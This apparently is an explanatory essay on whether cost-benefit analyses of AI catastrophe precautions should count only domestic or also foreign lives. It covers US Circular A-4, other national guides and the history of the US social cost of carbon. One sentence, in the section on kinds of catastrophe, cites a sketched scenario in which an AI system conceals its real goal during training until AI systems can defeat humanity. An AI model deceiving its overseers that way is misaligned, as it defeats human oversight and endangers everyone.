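# Domestic versus global standing in cost-benefit analysis of AI catastrophe

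## What standing means, and how the harm of an AI catastrophe divides between home and abroad

Governments use cost-benefit analysis to judge whether a rule or project is worth having. Analysts list the effects, put a money value on each, and subtract the costs from the benefits. They must first decide whose gains and losses to count. Economists say these people have standing. *Standing and Perspective in CBA*, a University of Queensland textbook chapter, gives the example of a new hospital in Moreton Bay that would also take pressure off hospitals in nearby Brisbane. That relief counts as a benefit only if Brisbane residents have standing, and leaving it out makes the hospital look less worthwhile.

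A domestic-only analysis gives standing only to a country's citizens and residents, while a global analysis gives it to people everywhere. The difference is small for a speed limit or a hospital, because nearly all the effects are domestic. It is very large for an AI catastrophe, an event in which the misuse of AI, or the loss of human control over it, kills a large share of humanity. About one person in 24 lives in the United States, so if such an event killed everyone, a domestic-only analysis of an American precaution would leave out about 96 percent of the deaths. Whether leaving them out changes the verdict depends on the monetary value of the remaining 4 percent.

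### From a risk to a sum of money

Analysts value most things by willingness to pay, the most that people would give up to have them. For safety, this means what people would give up for a small cut in their own risk of death. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, describe two ways to measure it. Researchers can survey people, or they can observe how much people spend on bike helmets and smoke alarms and how much extra pay they want for servicing a nuclear reactor. US agencies rely mainly on wages, while European agencies tend to prefer surveys.

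Suppose that 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to lower their risk of dying this year by 1 in 10,000. Together they would pay $10 million, and the lower risk would prevent one death among them on average. This total is called the value of a statistical life. The name is slightly misleading, because the figure is a rate of exchange between money and small risks, not the price of any particular person. The US Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 was $11.8 million, with a range from about $7 million to $16.5 million. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025) uses a round $10 million and notes that, at this value, a person would pay $100,000 to avoid a 1 percent risk of death.

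Analysts reduce future costs and benefits by a fixed percentage for each year of delay, called the discount rate, because money in hand could earn a return and because people prefer to have good things sooner. A benefit of $1 million ten years from now is worth about $744,000 today at a rate of 3 percent a year, and about $508,000 at 7 percent. The White House office that reviews regulations has told agencies to run their analyses at both rates, as Shulman and Thornley note. Over ten years, the choice of rate changes the result by about a third. Over a century it matters far more, because the same $1 million shrinks to roughly $52,000 at the lower rate and to little more than $1,000 at the higher one.

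### Who can have standing

Whittington and MacRae (1986) introduced the term in *The issue of standing in cost-benefit analysis*, borrowing it from the legal right to bring a case before a court. They thought that analysts paid too little attention to whose benefits they were counting, and they named foreigners, people in a country illegally, fetuses and criminals as awkward cases. They also distinguished several ways to have standing. People may take part in the decision, the analyst may count their preferences (or their welfare, if they cannot express preferences), or somebody they did not choose may represent them. An analyst could find out what a Kenyan would pay for an American rule, even though she has no vote on it, but someone who will be born in 2090 has no preferences to consult.

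Boardman, Greenberg and colleagues (2022), in *Standing in Cost‐Benefit Analysis*, divide standing into three questions: where the jurisdiction's boundary lies, who inside it counts, and which of their preferences count. Even a purely domestic analysis could count either citizens, including those living abroad, or residents, including foreign nationals. Dobes, in *Defining Regional “Standing” for Cost–Benefit Analysis in Federated Countries*, asks whether to count refugee claimants, and foreign tourists in a region considering a cyclone shelter. No government would turn tourists away from the shelter in a storm, so it seems odd to leave them out of the analysis. For an AI catastrophe, though, such cases change the domestic total only modestly, while extending the boundary from the nation to the world multiplies it.

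Discounting can shrink future people's interests almost to nothing even when they formally have standing. Legal Planet's *Whose Interests Count?* (2022) argues that too high a rate would conflict with a US environmental statute that makes each generation a trustee for the next, although the Supreme Court has held that provision unenforceable. If a catastrophe killed everyone, later generations would never exist. Shulman and Thornley acknowledge that many people deny this would be an overwhelming moral loss in addition to the deaths. The arithmetic below leaves future people out, so every total is too low for anyone who thinks the absence of later generations would be a great loss.

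Whittington and MacRae considered disputes between nations among the questions of standing "hardest to resolve". According to Dobes (2017), in *A Cross-Border Perspective on 'Standing' in Cost-Benefit Analysis*, they offered no rule and left the matter to the individual analyst. In the short debate that followed, Trumbull (1990), in *Who has standing in cost-benefit analysis?*, argued that a border does not oblige analysts to ignore effects on the other side. Whittington and MacRae replied by asking how far beyond the border analysts should count effects. Zerbe (1991), in *Does benefit cost analysis stand alone?*, treated standing as a matter of legal rights and recommended alternative calculations wherever the law was unclear. Dobes objects that giving decision-makers two answers does not help them decide.

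Neither objection has much force for a worldwide catastrophe. The counting stops at the world's population, which is known. Two calculations are also useful when they agree, because the decision-maker can then act without settling whether to count foreigners. Dobes's complaint applies only when the calculations disagree.

A domestic-only analysis can also count harm abroad to the extent that the country's own citizens care about it. Dobes takes an example from a standard textbook, in which American industry causes acid rain in Canada. An American analysis may include what US citizens would pay to spare Canada the damage, but it ignores what Canadians would pay because they have no standing.

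### The benefit formula

The benefit of a precaution against a deadly event is a product of four numbers:

benefit = fall in probability × share of people with standing who would die × number of people with standing × value per life

Suppose a precaution lowers the chance of an event that kills everyone by 0.1 percentage points. The U.S. Census Bureau's *World Population Day* (2026) puts the July 2026 population at 342,620,143 for the US and 8.2 billion for the world. If only US residents count, the precaution prevents about 343,000 deaths in expectation, worth $3.43 trillion at $10 million per life. If everyone counts, it prevents 8.2 million deaths in expectation, worth $82 trillion. The global total is about 24 times the domestic one, which is the ratio of the two populations.

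Values of a statistical life are based on willingness to pay, however, and people in poorer countries can pay less. Some analysts therefore scale the value to national income, though this is disputed. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) forecasts US output of $32.64 trillion and world output of $128 trillion, according to Voronoi's chart *The $128 Trillion Global Economy* (2026). US output per head is then about $95,000, and the $10 million value per life is about 105 times that. If every country's value per life is 105 times its own output per head, the average value per life worldwide is $1.6 million and the global benefit is $13.4 trillion. That is about 4 times the domestic benefit, the same as the ratio of world output to US output.

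Market exchange rates make poor countries look poorer than they are, because a dollar buys more there. The IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026) puts world output for the year at about $126 trillion at market rates and about $223 trillion after correcting for price differences. The correction uses American prices, so the US figure doesn't change and the multiplier rises to about 7.

The multiplier is much more certain than the totals. Nobody knows how much a given precaution lowers the chance of an AI catastrophe, but that unknown reduction applies to both the domestic and the global total, so it cancels in the ratio between them. The discount rate also cancels if the analyst uses one rate for everybody. Ten years' delay at 7 percent cuts the domestic total from $3.43 trillion to $1.74 trillion and the global total from $82 trillion to about $42 trillion, but the ratio is still 24.

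The totals call for more caution, because a cut of 1 in 1,000 is ten times the size of the risks researchers usually study, and $3.43 trillion is $10,000 for every US resident, about a tenth of average output. People who would pay $1,000 for a small cut may not pay ten times as much for one ten times larger. A global analysis also has to count foreigners' costs as well as their benefits. If a precaution delays useful AI products, foreigners who would have used them lose out too, so the net benefit need not grow by the full multiplier.

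Standing can also be partial. Dobes reports, on anecdotal evidence, that analysts in New South Wales weight benefits to people without standing at 40 percent. The same weight on foreign lives would reduce the American multiplier from 24 to about 10. If all lives are otherwise valued equally, a weight of 4.4 percent makes deaths abroad count as much in total as deaths at home.

### Small countries, and disasters that happen elsewhere

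The United States is an unusually favourable case for domestic-only analysis because it is both populous and rich. In a country of 5 million people with the same output per head, the same precaution would prevent 5,000 deaths in expectation, worth $50 billion. The global benefit would be unchanged, making it 1,640 times the domestic benefit if every life is valued equally, and about 270 times if values are scaled to income.

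A disaster that mostly strikes elsewhere has a similar effect on a large country. If the event would kill half of all people outside the United States but only 1 percent of US residents, the domestic benefit of a 0.1 percentage point cut in the risk falls to $34 billion.

| Who does the analysis, and what the event would do | Domestic benefit | Global benefit, equal value per life | Global benefit, value scaled to income |
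|---|---|---|---|
| United States; everyone dies | $3.43 trillion | $82 trillion (24 times) | $13.4 trillion (4 times) |
| Rich country of 5 million; everyone dies | $50 billion | $82 trillion (1,640 times) | $13.4 trillion (270 times) |
| United States; 1% die at home, half abroad | $34 billion | $39 trillion (1,150 times) | $5.0 trillion (150 times) |

If the catastrophe would kill everyone, an American precaution that costs less than $3.43 trillion passes a cost-benefit test on domestic benefits alone. Giving foreigners standing changes the result only for precautions that cost more than that but less than the global benefit. For the small country, or for the United States when most of the deaths are abroad, this range begins at a few tens of billions of dollars, and many serious precautions could fall within it.

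The kind of AI catastrophe therefore matters. Gilson (2026), in an article on Jones's work for Stanford's business school, describes two worst cases. In one, the power to kill everyone falls into the wrong hands, for instance through a virus that somebody designed with AI. In the other, a superhuman AI wipes out humanity, perhaps without malice. Neither would obviously spare the country that built the system. COVID-19 reached almost every community on Earth, and an engineered virus might do the same, though a rich country with good vaccine laboratories could lose a smaller share of its people. Shulman and Thornley sketch an AI system that performs well in training and conceals its real goal until AI systems together are strong enough to defeat any human response. Such a system would have no obvious reason to spare the country of the company that trained it.

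Deliberate attacks are more likely than other AI catastrophes to harm some countries much more than others. A government might use AI-designed weapons on its enemies, or a group might attack the power and food supplies of particular countries. Even then, the damage could spread. Shulman and Thornley warn that smoke from cities burning in a nuclear war might cool the planet enough to kill most crops far from any target, although some researchers doubt that the effect would be so severe. The multiplier of 24 therefore seems the better guide to loss of control and runaway pandemics, and the much larger multipliers seem the better guide to deliberate attacks.

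### Global public goods and free-riding

A lower chance of worldwide disaster is a global public good, like the eradication of smallpox, because every country benefits whether or not it paid. Countries tend to provide too little of such goods, even when none of them is behaving badly. A government that counts only its own residents will add precautions until the last dollar spent brings one dollar of benefit at home. It will stop there even though, in the American case, that last dollar would also bring $3 of benefit abroad with values scaled to income, or $23 with equal values.

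Sharing the cost can make a precaution worthwhile for every country. No country alone would buy a $6 trillion precaution that achieves the 0.1 point cut, since even the United States gains only $3.43 trillion from it. But if all countries split the cost in proportion to income, each would pay less than 5 percent of one year's output for a benefit worth more than 10 percent of it. The United States would pay about $1.5 trillion.

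The threat to the bargain is free-riding, which means leaving others to pay for something you benefit from anyway. If the United States stayed out and the rest of the world went ahead, Americans would get their $3.43 trillion of safety for nothing, and the others would still gain more than they spent. The country of 5 million would be even more tempted to stay out, because its share is about $22 billion and losing it would hardly affect the project. But if enough governments reason this way, nobody buys the precaution, and all of them are worse off than if they had paid.

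## What official guides tell analysts to do about effects abroad

Government analysts seldom choose whose gains and losses to count. A finance ministry, or in the United States the White House, issues a guide that every department follows. Nearly all these guides give standing to the home population. They differ mainly in how they treat effects on everyone else. Depending on the guide, analysts must report those effects in a separate table, may add them to the main total under certain conditions, or may ignore them.

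To see the differences, suppose the US government requires a licence for training very capable AI models and grants it only to developers who pass safety tests. The licence costs US residents $60 billion, mostly by delaying useful products, and costs people abroad $15 billion for the same reason. It lowers the chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone by 1 in 100,000, a hundredth of the reduction in the earlier arithmetic. In expectation it prevents about 3,400 deaths in the United States, worth $34 billion at $10 million per life, and about 78,600 deaths elsewhere. The deaths avoided abroad are worth $786 billion if analysts value every life equally, or about $100 billion if they scale the value to national income.

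US residents therefore lose $26 billion on the licence, while the world as a whole gains at least $59 billion.

### The American rule of 2003

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal agencies, issued Circular A-4 in 2003. Agencies follow it when they write a regulatory impact analysis, which sets out the expected costs and benefits of a proposed rule. OMB's regulatory office then reviews the rule. The AI licence would have to go through this process. Agencies must analyse any rule with an annual effect on the economy of $100 million or more, and since February 2025 even independent agencies have had to submit their rules for review, as Graham and Noe note in *Durable Changes in White House Regulatory Review?* (2026).

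In two sentences, OMB told agencies to focus their analysis on gains and losses to American citizens and residents, and to report effects beyond the border separately (Hay and Xie (2023), in *Circular A-4*). The economist Joseph Cordes points out that this limits the role of foreign effects but does not forbid agencies to include them (Cordes (2026), in *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship*). Graham and Noe, who worked in OMB's regulatory office from 2001 to 2006, say agencies were allowed to produce the separate report.

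For the licence, the main total would show $34 billion of benefits and $60 billion of costs, a net loss of $26 billion. The agency could report the 78,600 deaths avoided abroad and the $15 billion cost to foreign customers in a separate table. If it chose not to evaluate foreign effects, its readers would see only the net loss.

Deciding what counts as domestic also takes some judgement. The Census Bureau's population figure leaves out Americans who live abroad, but they are citizens, so their lives belong in the main total. Each million of them adds about $100 million to the benefits. If foreigners own a fifth of the companies that need licences, then on a literal reading a fifth of the lost profits belongs in the foreign table. Neither adjustment is likely to close a gap of $26 billion.

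The 2003 text has no formula for combining the two tables. The official who signs the rule can read both and decide that 78,600 foreign lives justify a domestic loss. Defending that decision in court might be harder. Graham and Noe argue that American judges increasingly expect agencies to show that a rule does more good than harm, and they cite *Michigan v. EPA* (2015), in which the Supreme Court held that no regulation is "appropriate" if it does significantly more harm than good. The outcome of that case didn't depend on whether good done to foreigners counts. Congress could remove the doubt by requiring the agency, in the licensing law, to weigh risks to people everywhere.

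### The 2023 version

OMB published a draft revision in April 2023 and the final text that November. The default stayed the same. Bergeson & Campbell, a law firm, summarised the new Circular as keeping the focus primarily on US citizens and residents. But agencies gained permission to make a global analysis their main one, and OMB described four circumstances in which this might be appropriate:

- Harm to foreigners is a useful proxy for harm to Americans that is hard to estimate directly.
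- Harm to foreigners is a useful proxy for damage to national interests, such as security, that the losses of individual Americans do not fully capture.
- Counting worldwide effects would encourage other countries to regulate the same harm, or to keep up the efforts they already make.
- A treaty or a domestic law requires or supports a global calculation.

The proxy arguments are weak for the AI licence because an agency can estimate American deaths directly from the population and does not need to infer them from deaths in India. These arguments would be stronger for a lesser disaster that killed many people abroad and affected the United States through war or disrupted trade. The legal argument depends on which treaties the country has joined.

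The remaining reason, encouraging other governments to act, does not require an agency to give foreigners standing, although it looks like the best argument for doing so here. Americans are exposed to models trained in other countries, and a US licence does nothing about those unless other governments follow. If they do, and their licences lower the risk by another 1 in 100,000, the benefit to US residents doubles to about $68 billion and the US licence passes the cost-benefit test on domestic benefits alone. The second $34 billion belongs in the main total even under the 2003 text, because it goes to Americans. To count it, the agency needs evidence that other governments will respond.

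Agencies that chose a global analysis had to add a supplementary one for US citizens and residents, unless they could not separate the effects "in a practical and reasonably accurate manner", according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A4* (2023). For the licence, the main total would show 82,000 deaths avoided and $75 billion of costs. The loss to US residents would appear only in the supplementary analysis, or not at all if the agency claimed the exception.

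### What the reviewers thought

In *Individual Peer Reviewer Comments on Proposed OMB Circular No. A-4* (2023), Aldy, Blomquist and colleagues gave OMB nine separate reviews of the draft. Eight reviewers commented on geographic scope, and most of them wanted the domestic figure reported separately.

W. Kip Viscusi, an economist known for work on the value of a statistical life, argued most firmly for a domestic focus. He held that US policy exists to reflect the preferences of US citizens, not to promote the welfare of the world, so the primary analysis should be of benefits to the United States. He still supported reporting global benefits where they were relevant, as with climate change. Cary Coglianese approved of separate tables because they give the public more information. Glenn Blomquist worried about the exception for inseparable effects, because an agency could use it to include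 global effects in its main total.

Kenneth Gillingham disagreed. He thought a global analysis was correct whenever a rule's effects are global, and he warned that a quick domestic estimate could mislead even about the United States. It would omit Americans overseas, indirect effects, and other countries' responses to American policy. Graham and Noe answer the practical part of this objection for climate rules. They find it implausible that an agency could not also produce a rough national estimate, given how uncertain the global ones already are.

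Each country's share of the harm is easier to estimate for the AI licence than for carbon. To divide climate damage between countries, an analyst needs to know about local crops, coastlines and heat, whereas deaths in a catastrophe that kills everyone can be divided in proportion to population. Gillingham's point about foreign responses still applies, since nobody knows how many governments would copy an American licence. But that uncertainty affects the global estimate too, and an agency can show it as a range.

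Joseph Aldy said that an agency that counts foreign benefits should explain how it would tell other countries it had done so, and how it would use the wider figure to get them to act. That would make it possible to test the argument that counting foreign benefits encourages other countries to act. Scott Farrow found the draft's appeal to strategic interests unconvincing unless existing US law supported it.

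### Whose money measures a foreign benefit

The reviewers also disagreed about how to value the effects in the foreign table. William Pizer wanted analysts to value them at what foreigners themselves would pay. For the licence, this gives the income-scaled figure of about $100 billion, or $85 billion after subtracting the $15 billion cost to foreign customers.

Cordes, also one of the nine, started from what Americans would pay to help people abroad. He read the research as showing that they would pay something, but less than a dollar for each dollar of benefit to a foreigner. He cautiously proposed reporting global benefits separately and as a range. The full foreign value would be the upper bound, and the agency would discount it to reflect Americans' willingness to pay.

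This approach can reverse the result for the licence without giving foreigners standing. US residents lose $26 billion, and the net gain abroad is $85 billion. If US residents value each dollar of foreign gain at about 30 cents or more, that value offsets their own loss. This works out to a one-time payment of about $75 per US resident to spare people abroad this risk, which many might be willing to make. Researchers could ask them in a survey, but people find it hard to put a price on a risk as small as 1 in 100,000, and in many surveys the answers barely change when the risk becomes ten times larger.

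Cordes also objected to a passage in the draft that let agencies omit the separate domestic figure if it would be "misleading or confusing". He expected agencies to apply that test differently. An AI regulator and an environmental regulator could face risks of the same size and reach opposite conclusions, only because one thought the domestic figure would confuse its readers.

### Withdrawal, and the position in 2026

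The 2023 version applied to proposed rules from March 2024 and to the remaining final rules from 1 January 2025, but President Trump's Executive Order 14192 restored the 2003 version on 31 January 2025. Cordes confirmed that the 2003 version was still the guiding document in February 2026, although a separate White House memorandum of May 2025, M-25-27, covers greenhouse gases. An agency that proposed the AI licence under the 2003 version would report a main total of minus $26 billion.

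Graham and Noe expect a future administration to require both a national and a global estimate for climate rules and to let policymakers decide how much weight to give each. They acknowledge a possible bias, since they helped to establish some of the practices that the Biden administration changed. Still, their proposal is close to what most of the peer reviewers wanted. It would also work well for the licence, because the two totals support opposite conclusions and officials ought to know that before they decide.

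The return to the 2003 text also changed the discount rate. Agencies used a single rate of 2 percent under the 2023 version and now report results at 3 and 7 percent again. Suppose the licence's costs of $75 billion fall today but the lower risk arrives in ten years. The benefit to US residents is then about $28 billion at 2 percent, $25 billion at 3 percent and $17 billion at 7 percent, so the licence fails on domestic benefits at every rate. Including foreigners at income-scaled values raises the benefit to about $110 billion, $100 billion and $68 billion, so the licence passes at 2 and 3 percent but still fails at 7 percent.

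Nobody knows how much a licence would lower the risk, but a real agency could instead calculate how large the reduction must be for the benefits to equal the costs. Cordes recommends this break-even analysis for effects that agencies cannot express in money, and it works just as well for an unknown probability. If the benefits arrive at once and only US residents count, the licence must lower the chance of catastrophe by at least 1 in 57,000. The threshold falls to 1 in 179,000 if everyone counts at income-scaled values, and to about 1 in 1.1 million if every life has the same value. Officials who cannot estimate the reduction may still be confident that it exceeds one of these thresholds. If they believe it is above 1 in 57,000, they don't need to settle who has standing, because the benefits exceed the costs in all three cases.

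### Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand and the European Union

Other rich countries use the same default. The table below assumes that each government adopts a licence with the same effect on worldwide risk. This overstates the effect small countries could have, because they have few developers to license.

| Guide | Deaths avoided in the main total | What analysts report separately | What can drop out |
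|---|---|---|---|
| US Circular A-4, 2003 version | 3,400 | Deaths avoided and costs abroad | All foreign effects, if the agency does not evaluate them |
| US Circular A-4, 2023 version, global analysis | 82,000 | Effects on US citizens and residents | The separate US figure, if the agency cannot isolate it |
| UK Green Book | 690 | Foreign effects, where they matter to the decision | Other foreign effects |
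| Canada's cost-benefit guide | 410 | Foreign effects, if the department describes them | Most foreign effects other than climate damage |
| Australian guidance | 280 | Foreign effects, if the department describes them | Most foreign effects |
| New Zealand Treasury guide | 53 | Foreign effects, if the department describes them | Most foreign effects |
| EU Better Regulation toolbox | 4,500 | Significant effects on countries outside the EU | Money values for those effects |

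British ministries use the Treasury's Green Book. In the 2022 edition, the relevant costs and benefits are those to UK society as a whole. The 2003 edition told analysts to quantify effects on non-residents separately if these might change the conclusion, but said that a proposal with a net cost to the UK should generally not go ahead, even if it had a net benefit overall. Under that rule, a British version of the licence would generally be rejected if its domestic costs exceeded its domestic benefits, however many lives it saved abroad. American officials working under the 2003 Circular have more freedom, because OMB did not tell them which table to base the decision on.

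Aid is an obvious exception in Britain. A vaccination programme in Malawi is meant to help Malawians, so an appraisal that left them out would show only costs. Carbon is a less obvious exception. British analysts value a tonne of carbon dioxide at the cost of cutting emissions in line with the country's climate targets, so they don't have to work out how much of the damage falls on foreigners. Parliament and ministers settled that question when they set the targets. The same method would work for AI only if a government first decided how much catastrophic risk to accept.

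Canada's exception for greenhouse gases works differently. The Treasury Board Secretariat's guide to cost-benefit analysis gives standing to Canadians, but departments value a tonne of carbon dioxide by the damage it does worldwide. A Canadian climate rule can therefore pass mainly because of its benefits to people in other countries. An AI rule that prevented the same amount of harm to the same people could fail, because most of those benefits would be left out of its main total. A practical reason for the difference is that Canada has an agreed price for a tonne of carbon dioxide and nothing similar for a small cut in the risk of an AI catastrophe, but it is hard to see a principle that would justify it.

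Australia and New Zealand also take a national view. At $10 million per life, the 53 deaths avoided in New Zealand are worth $530 million, so a licence that cost New Zealand residents $1 billion would fail a cost-benefit test there.

The European Commission is unusual because its home population spans 27 countries. Its analyses count a death avoided in Greece as much as one avoided in Germany, so a licence for the whole EU would add about 4,500 avoided deaths to the main total. If each member state analysed its own licence separately, Greece would count about 100. Commission officials must also look for significant effects outside the EU. They pay particular attention to developing countries, because the EU's treaties require it to consider development aims in policies likely to affect them. A written description is enough to meet this duty. The toolbox gives no rate for converting a Kenyan's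 safety into an amount that can be added to a Belgian's costs, so the Commission's analysis could describe the licence's largest benefit only in words, while giving European costs in figures.

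## The US social cost of carbon, 2008 to 2026

American agencies have argued about standing for longer over carbon dioxide than over anything else. The gas mixes through the atmosphere, so a tonne emitted in Ohio does the same damage as a tonne emitted in India, and most of that damage falls outside the United States. Agencies calculate a rule's climate benefit by multiplying the tonnes of emissions it prevents by the social cost of carbon, the dollar value of the damage from one more tonne. A global figure includes damage everywhere, while a domestic figure includes only damage in the United States.

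### A fuel economy rule with no value for carbon

In April 2006 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) issued fuel economy standards for light trucks. It set them by adding fuel-saving technologies to each manufacturer's planned fleet until the next improvement would cost as much as it was worth, so leaving out a benefit would make the standards weaker. The calculation included fuel savings, refinery pollution and traffic noise, but NHTSA gave the reduction in carbon dioxide no value because it thought published estimates varied too widely.

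States and environmental groups challenged the rule and won on this point in the Ninth Circuit's *Center for Biological Diversity v. NHTSA* (2008). Commenters had offered NHTSA values from $8 to $26.50 per ton of carbon dioxide. A National Academy of Sciences committee, whose report the agency used for other purposes, had chosen $50 per ton of carbon, equivalent to $13.60 per ton of carbon dioxide. NHTSA's lawyer conceded that the range began at $3 per ton of carbon, but insisted that the agency had assigned no value rather than a value of zero. The judges wrote, "We fail to see the difference," and held that the omission was arbitrary because the true value, whatever it was, was "certainly not zero".

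The judges did not say whether NHTSA had to count global damage or only domestic damage, and agencies gave different answers. In 2008, the Department of Transportation proposed a domestic figure of $7 per tonne of carbon dioxide (in 2006 dollars). Its final rule for 2011 models used two figures, $2 for damage in the United States and $33 for damage worldwide (in 2007 dollars). The Department of Energy used a domestic range of $0 to $20. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) published preliminary global estimates of $40 and $68, depending on the discount rate.

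### The working group's global figure

The Obama administration formed the Interagency Working Group on Social Cost of Carbon in 2009 so that every agency would use the same estimates. The group began with interim values from published studies, then issued its own in the *Technical Support Document* (2010). It gave equal weight to three economic models of climate change, DICE, PAGE and FUND. Each model converts emissions into a concentration of carbon dioxide in the air, the concentration into a temperature, and the temperature into economic damage. Analysts run a model with and without some extra emissions, discount the difference in damage to the present, and divide by the number of extra tonnes.

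The central figure was $21 for a tonne emitted in 2010, in 2007 dollars, at a discount rate of 3 percent. The group also gave agencies estimates of $5 at a rate of 5 percent and $35 at 2.5 percent. A fourth figure, $65, was the 95th percentile of the results at 3 percent and represented the chance that warming would turn out much worse than expected. The models treated catastrophe differently. DICE added an expected loss taken from a survey of experts, and PAGE included a chance of disaster that rose once the temperature passed a threshold. FUND's developer counted extreme climate scenarios among the "big unknowns" that the model left out.

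The choice of a global figure broke with earlier practice, which had put more emphasis on domestic damage. The group gave two reasons. First, American emissions cause damage all over the world, so only a global figure captures the full harm. Second, even cutting American emissions to zero would be far from enough, so other countries had to act too, and the government was urging them to. The group also noted that the relevant laws are usually ambiguous and allow either measure.

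The first reason shows that a domestic figure leaves out most of the damage, which nobody disputed, but it doesn't show that an American agency should count the rest. The second reason depends on how other governments respond, as does the same argument for the AI licence.

The group still told agencies how to calculate a domestic figure if they wanted one. In the FUND model, with discount rates of 2.5 or 3 percent, the United States received about 7 to 10 percent of the global benefit of cutting emissions. If every country lost the same fraction of its income to climate change, the US share of the benefit would equal the US share of world output, then about 23 percent. The group settled on a range of 7 to 23 percent and called it "approximate, provisional, and highly speculative". At those percentages, $1.50 to $4.90 of the $21 figure was damage to the United States, so the global figure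 was 4 to 14 times the domestic one.

Part of the uncertainty comes from harm that begins abroad and then reaches Americans. FUND did not include how migration or political collapse elsewhere would affect the United States, so its estimate of the US share of damages was probably too low.

Some economists give extra weight to losses in poor countries, because losing $500 hurts more where the average income is $2,000 than where it is $40,000. The group rejected these weights for American regulation, so its global figure resembles the income-scaled totals for AI catastrophe more than the totals that value every life equally.

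### The switch to domestic damage in 2017

Revised models later raised the global figure. In 2015, EPA used a value of $40 per short ton ($44 per metric tonne), in 2011 dollars, for emissions in 2020 to support the Clean Power Plan, its rule on carbon dioxide from power stations.

In March 2017, President Trump issued Executive Order 13783, which disbanded the working group, withdrew its estimates and directed agencies to follow the 2003 version of Circular A-4. EPA kept similar models but counted only damage in the United States and reported results at discount rates of 3 and 7 percent. *Why the Social Cost of Carbon Is a Red Herring* (Taylor 2018) compares EPA's new analysis of the Clean Power Plan with the one from 2015. The social cost of carbon had fallen from $44 a tonne to $6 at a rate of 3 percent, and to $1 at 7 percent.

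EPA used similar figures in later rules. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2025), a 2019 power plant rule used a range of $1 to $8, in 2016 dollars, and the low estimates contributed to several decisions to repeal or revise earlier rules.

In 2020 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the domestic estimates were about one-seventh of the earlier global ones. At a discount rate of 3 percent, the estimate for a tonne emitted in 2020 had fallen from $50 to $7, in 2018 dollars. Because both figures use the same rate, the drop reflects the change in standing, not discounting.

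Taylor points out that the 2017 analysis also had no estimate for unusually bad outcomes. In 2015 that estimate was $120 per short ton, three times the central figure. Limiting standing to Americans did not require dropping it, because an unusually bad outcome would harm Americans too. The omission would matter more for a risk like AI catastrophe than it did for carbon, because preventing the bad outcome is the whole reason for the rule.

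### Separating standing from the discount rate

In 2017 EPA began counting only domestic damage and also applied a 7 percent discount rate. Critics often attribute the whole fall from $44 to $1 to one of these changes. The table below shows the effect of each change separately. Three of the figures come from the two analyses of the Clean Power Plan. The fourth, a global figure at 7 percent, is based on the assumption that the American share of the damage is the same at both discount rates.

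| Discount rate | Damage worldwide | Damage in the United States only |
|---|---|---|
| 3 percent | $44 | $6 |
| 7 percent | about $7 | $1 |

*Dollars per metric tonne emitted in 2020, in 2011 dollars.*

Counting only Americans cuts the social cost of carbon from $44 to $6. Raising the discount rate to 7 percent while still counting everyone cuts it to about $7, so the two changes have about the same effect. Together they cut it to $1. The $7 estimate is rough because EPA rounded the $1 figure. If the unrounded figure was between $0.50 and $1.50, the global figure at 7 percent is between about $4 and $11.

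In the 2010 estimates, raising the discount rate from 3 to 5 percent reduced the global figure from $21.40 to $4.70. Keeping the rate at 3 percent and counting only US damages, at the highest share of global damages in the group's range, gives $4.90. An official who wanted a low number could have made either change and got nearly the same result.

The discount rate changes the social cost of carbon this much because a tonne emitted today does damage for centuries. An AI catastrophe might come much sooner. Over ten years, the higher rate removes only about a third of a precaution's value, while counting only Americans removes at least three quarters. Standing is therefore likely to matter more than the discount rate for AI, unless the danger is many decades away.

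### The global figure returns

President Biden re-established the working group in January 2021 through Executive Order 13990. The group restored its earlier global estimates and adjusted them for inflation. The central estimate became $51 per tonne emitted in 2020, in 2020 dollars and at a 3 percent discount rate. The models had barely changed since 2017, so nearly all of the rise from $7 came from counting climate damages outside the United States again.

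The Congressional Research Service reports that supporters of a global figure pointed to harm abroad that spreads to the United States and to emissions cuts that other countries might make in return, while opponents doubted that other countries would fully reciprocate. These arguments resembled those made about Circular A-4 in 2023.

EPA published new estimates in 2023, after the National Academies had recommended changes to the models and the discounting. Its central figure was $190 for a tonne emitted in 2020, in 2020 dollars and at a discount rate of 2 percent. Both this figure and the earlier $51 were global, so the increase did not come from a change in standing. It came from newer science and modelling and from lower discount rates, as the estimates for 2030 emissions show. At 2.5 percent, the working group's figure was $89 and EPA's was $140, so newer science and modelling added a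 little over half. Lowering the rate to 1.5 percent raised EPA's figure to $380.

The same report included partial estimates for the United States alone. In two of EPA's damage models, the domestic harm from a tonne emitted in 2030 was less than $20, compared with a global figure of $230. That makes the American share at most about 9 percent, near the bottom of the range from 2010. EPA called the estimates partial because the models covered only some kinds of damage, such as heat deaths and farm losses, and omitted most of the ways harm abroad affects the United States. Bilal and Känzig have since estimated a far higher domestic cost.

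Agencies stated these figures for different emission years and in different years' dollars. A tonne emitted later does more damage because it adds to a climate that has already warmed. The last column of the next table converts each figure to 2020 dollars per tonne emitted in 2020, using general inflation and each agency's own schedule for later emissions.

| Year and document | Damage counted | Discount rate | Official figure per tonne | Converted figure |
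|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2008, proposed fuel economy rule | United States | – | $7 (2011 emissions, 2006 dollars) | $11 |
| 2009, fuel economy rule for 2011 models | United States; world | – | $2; $33 (2007 emissions, 2007 dollars) | $3; $55 |
| 2010, working group | World | 3% | $21 (2010 emissions, 2007 dollars) | $32 |
| 2015, Clean Power Plan | World | 3% | $44 (2020 emissions, 2011 dollars) | $51 |
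| 2017, new analysis of the Clean Power Plan | United States | 3%; 7% | $6; $1 (2020 emissions, 2011 dollars) | $7; $1 |
| 2021, restored working group | World | 3% | $51 (2020 emissions, 2020 dollars) | $51 |
| 2023, EPA | World | 2% | $190 (2020 emissions, 2020 dollars) | $190 |

### How courts treated the choice

Federal judges have heard several challenges to these figures, but none of the rulings settled whether agencies must count people abroad.

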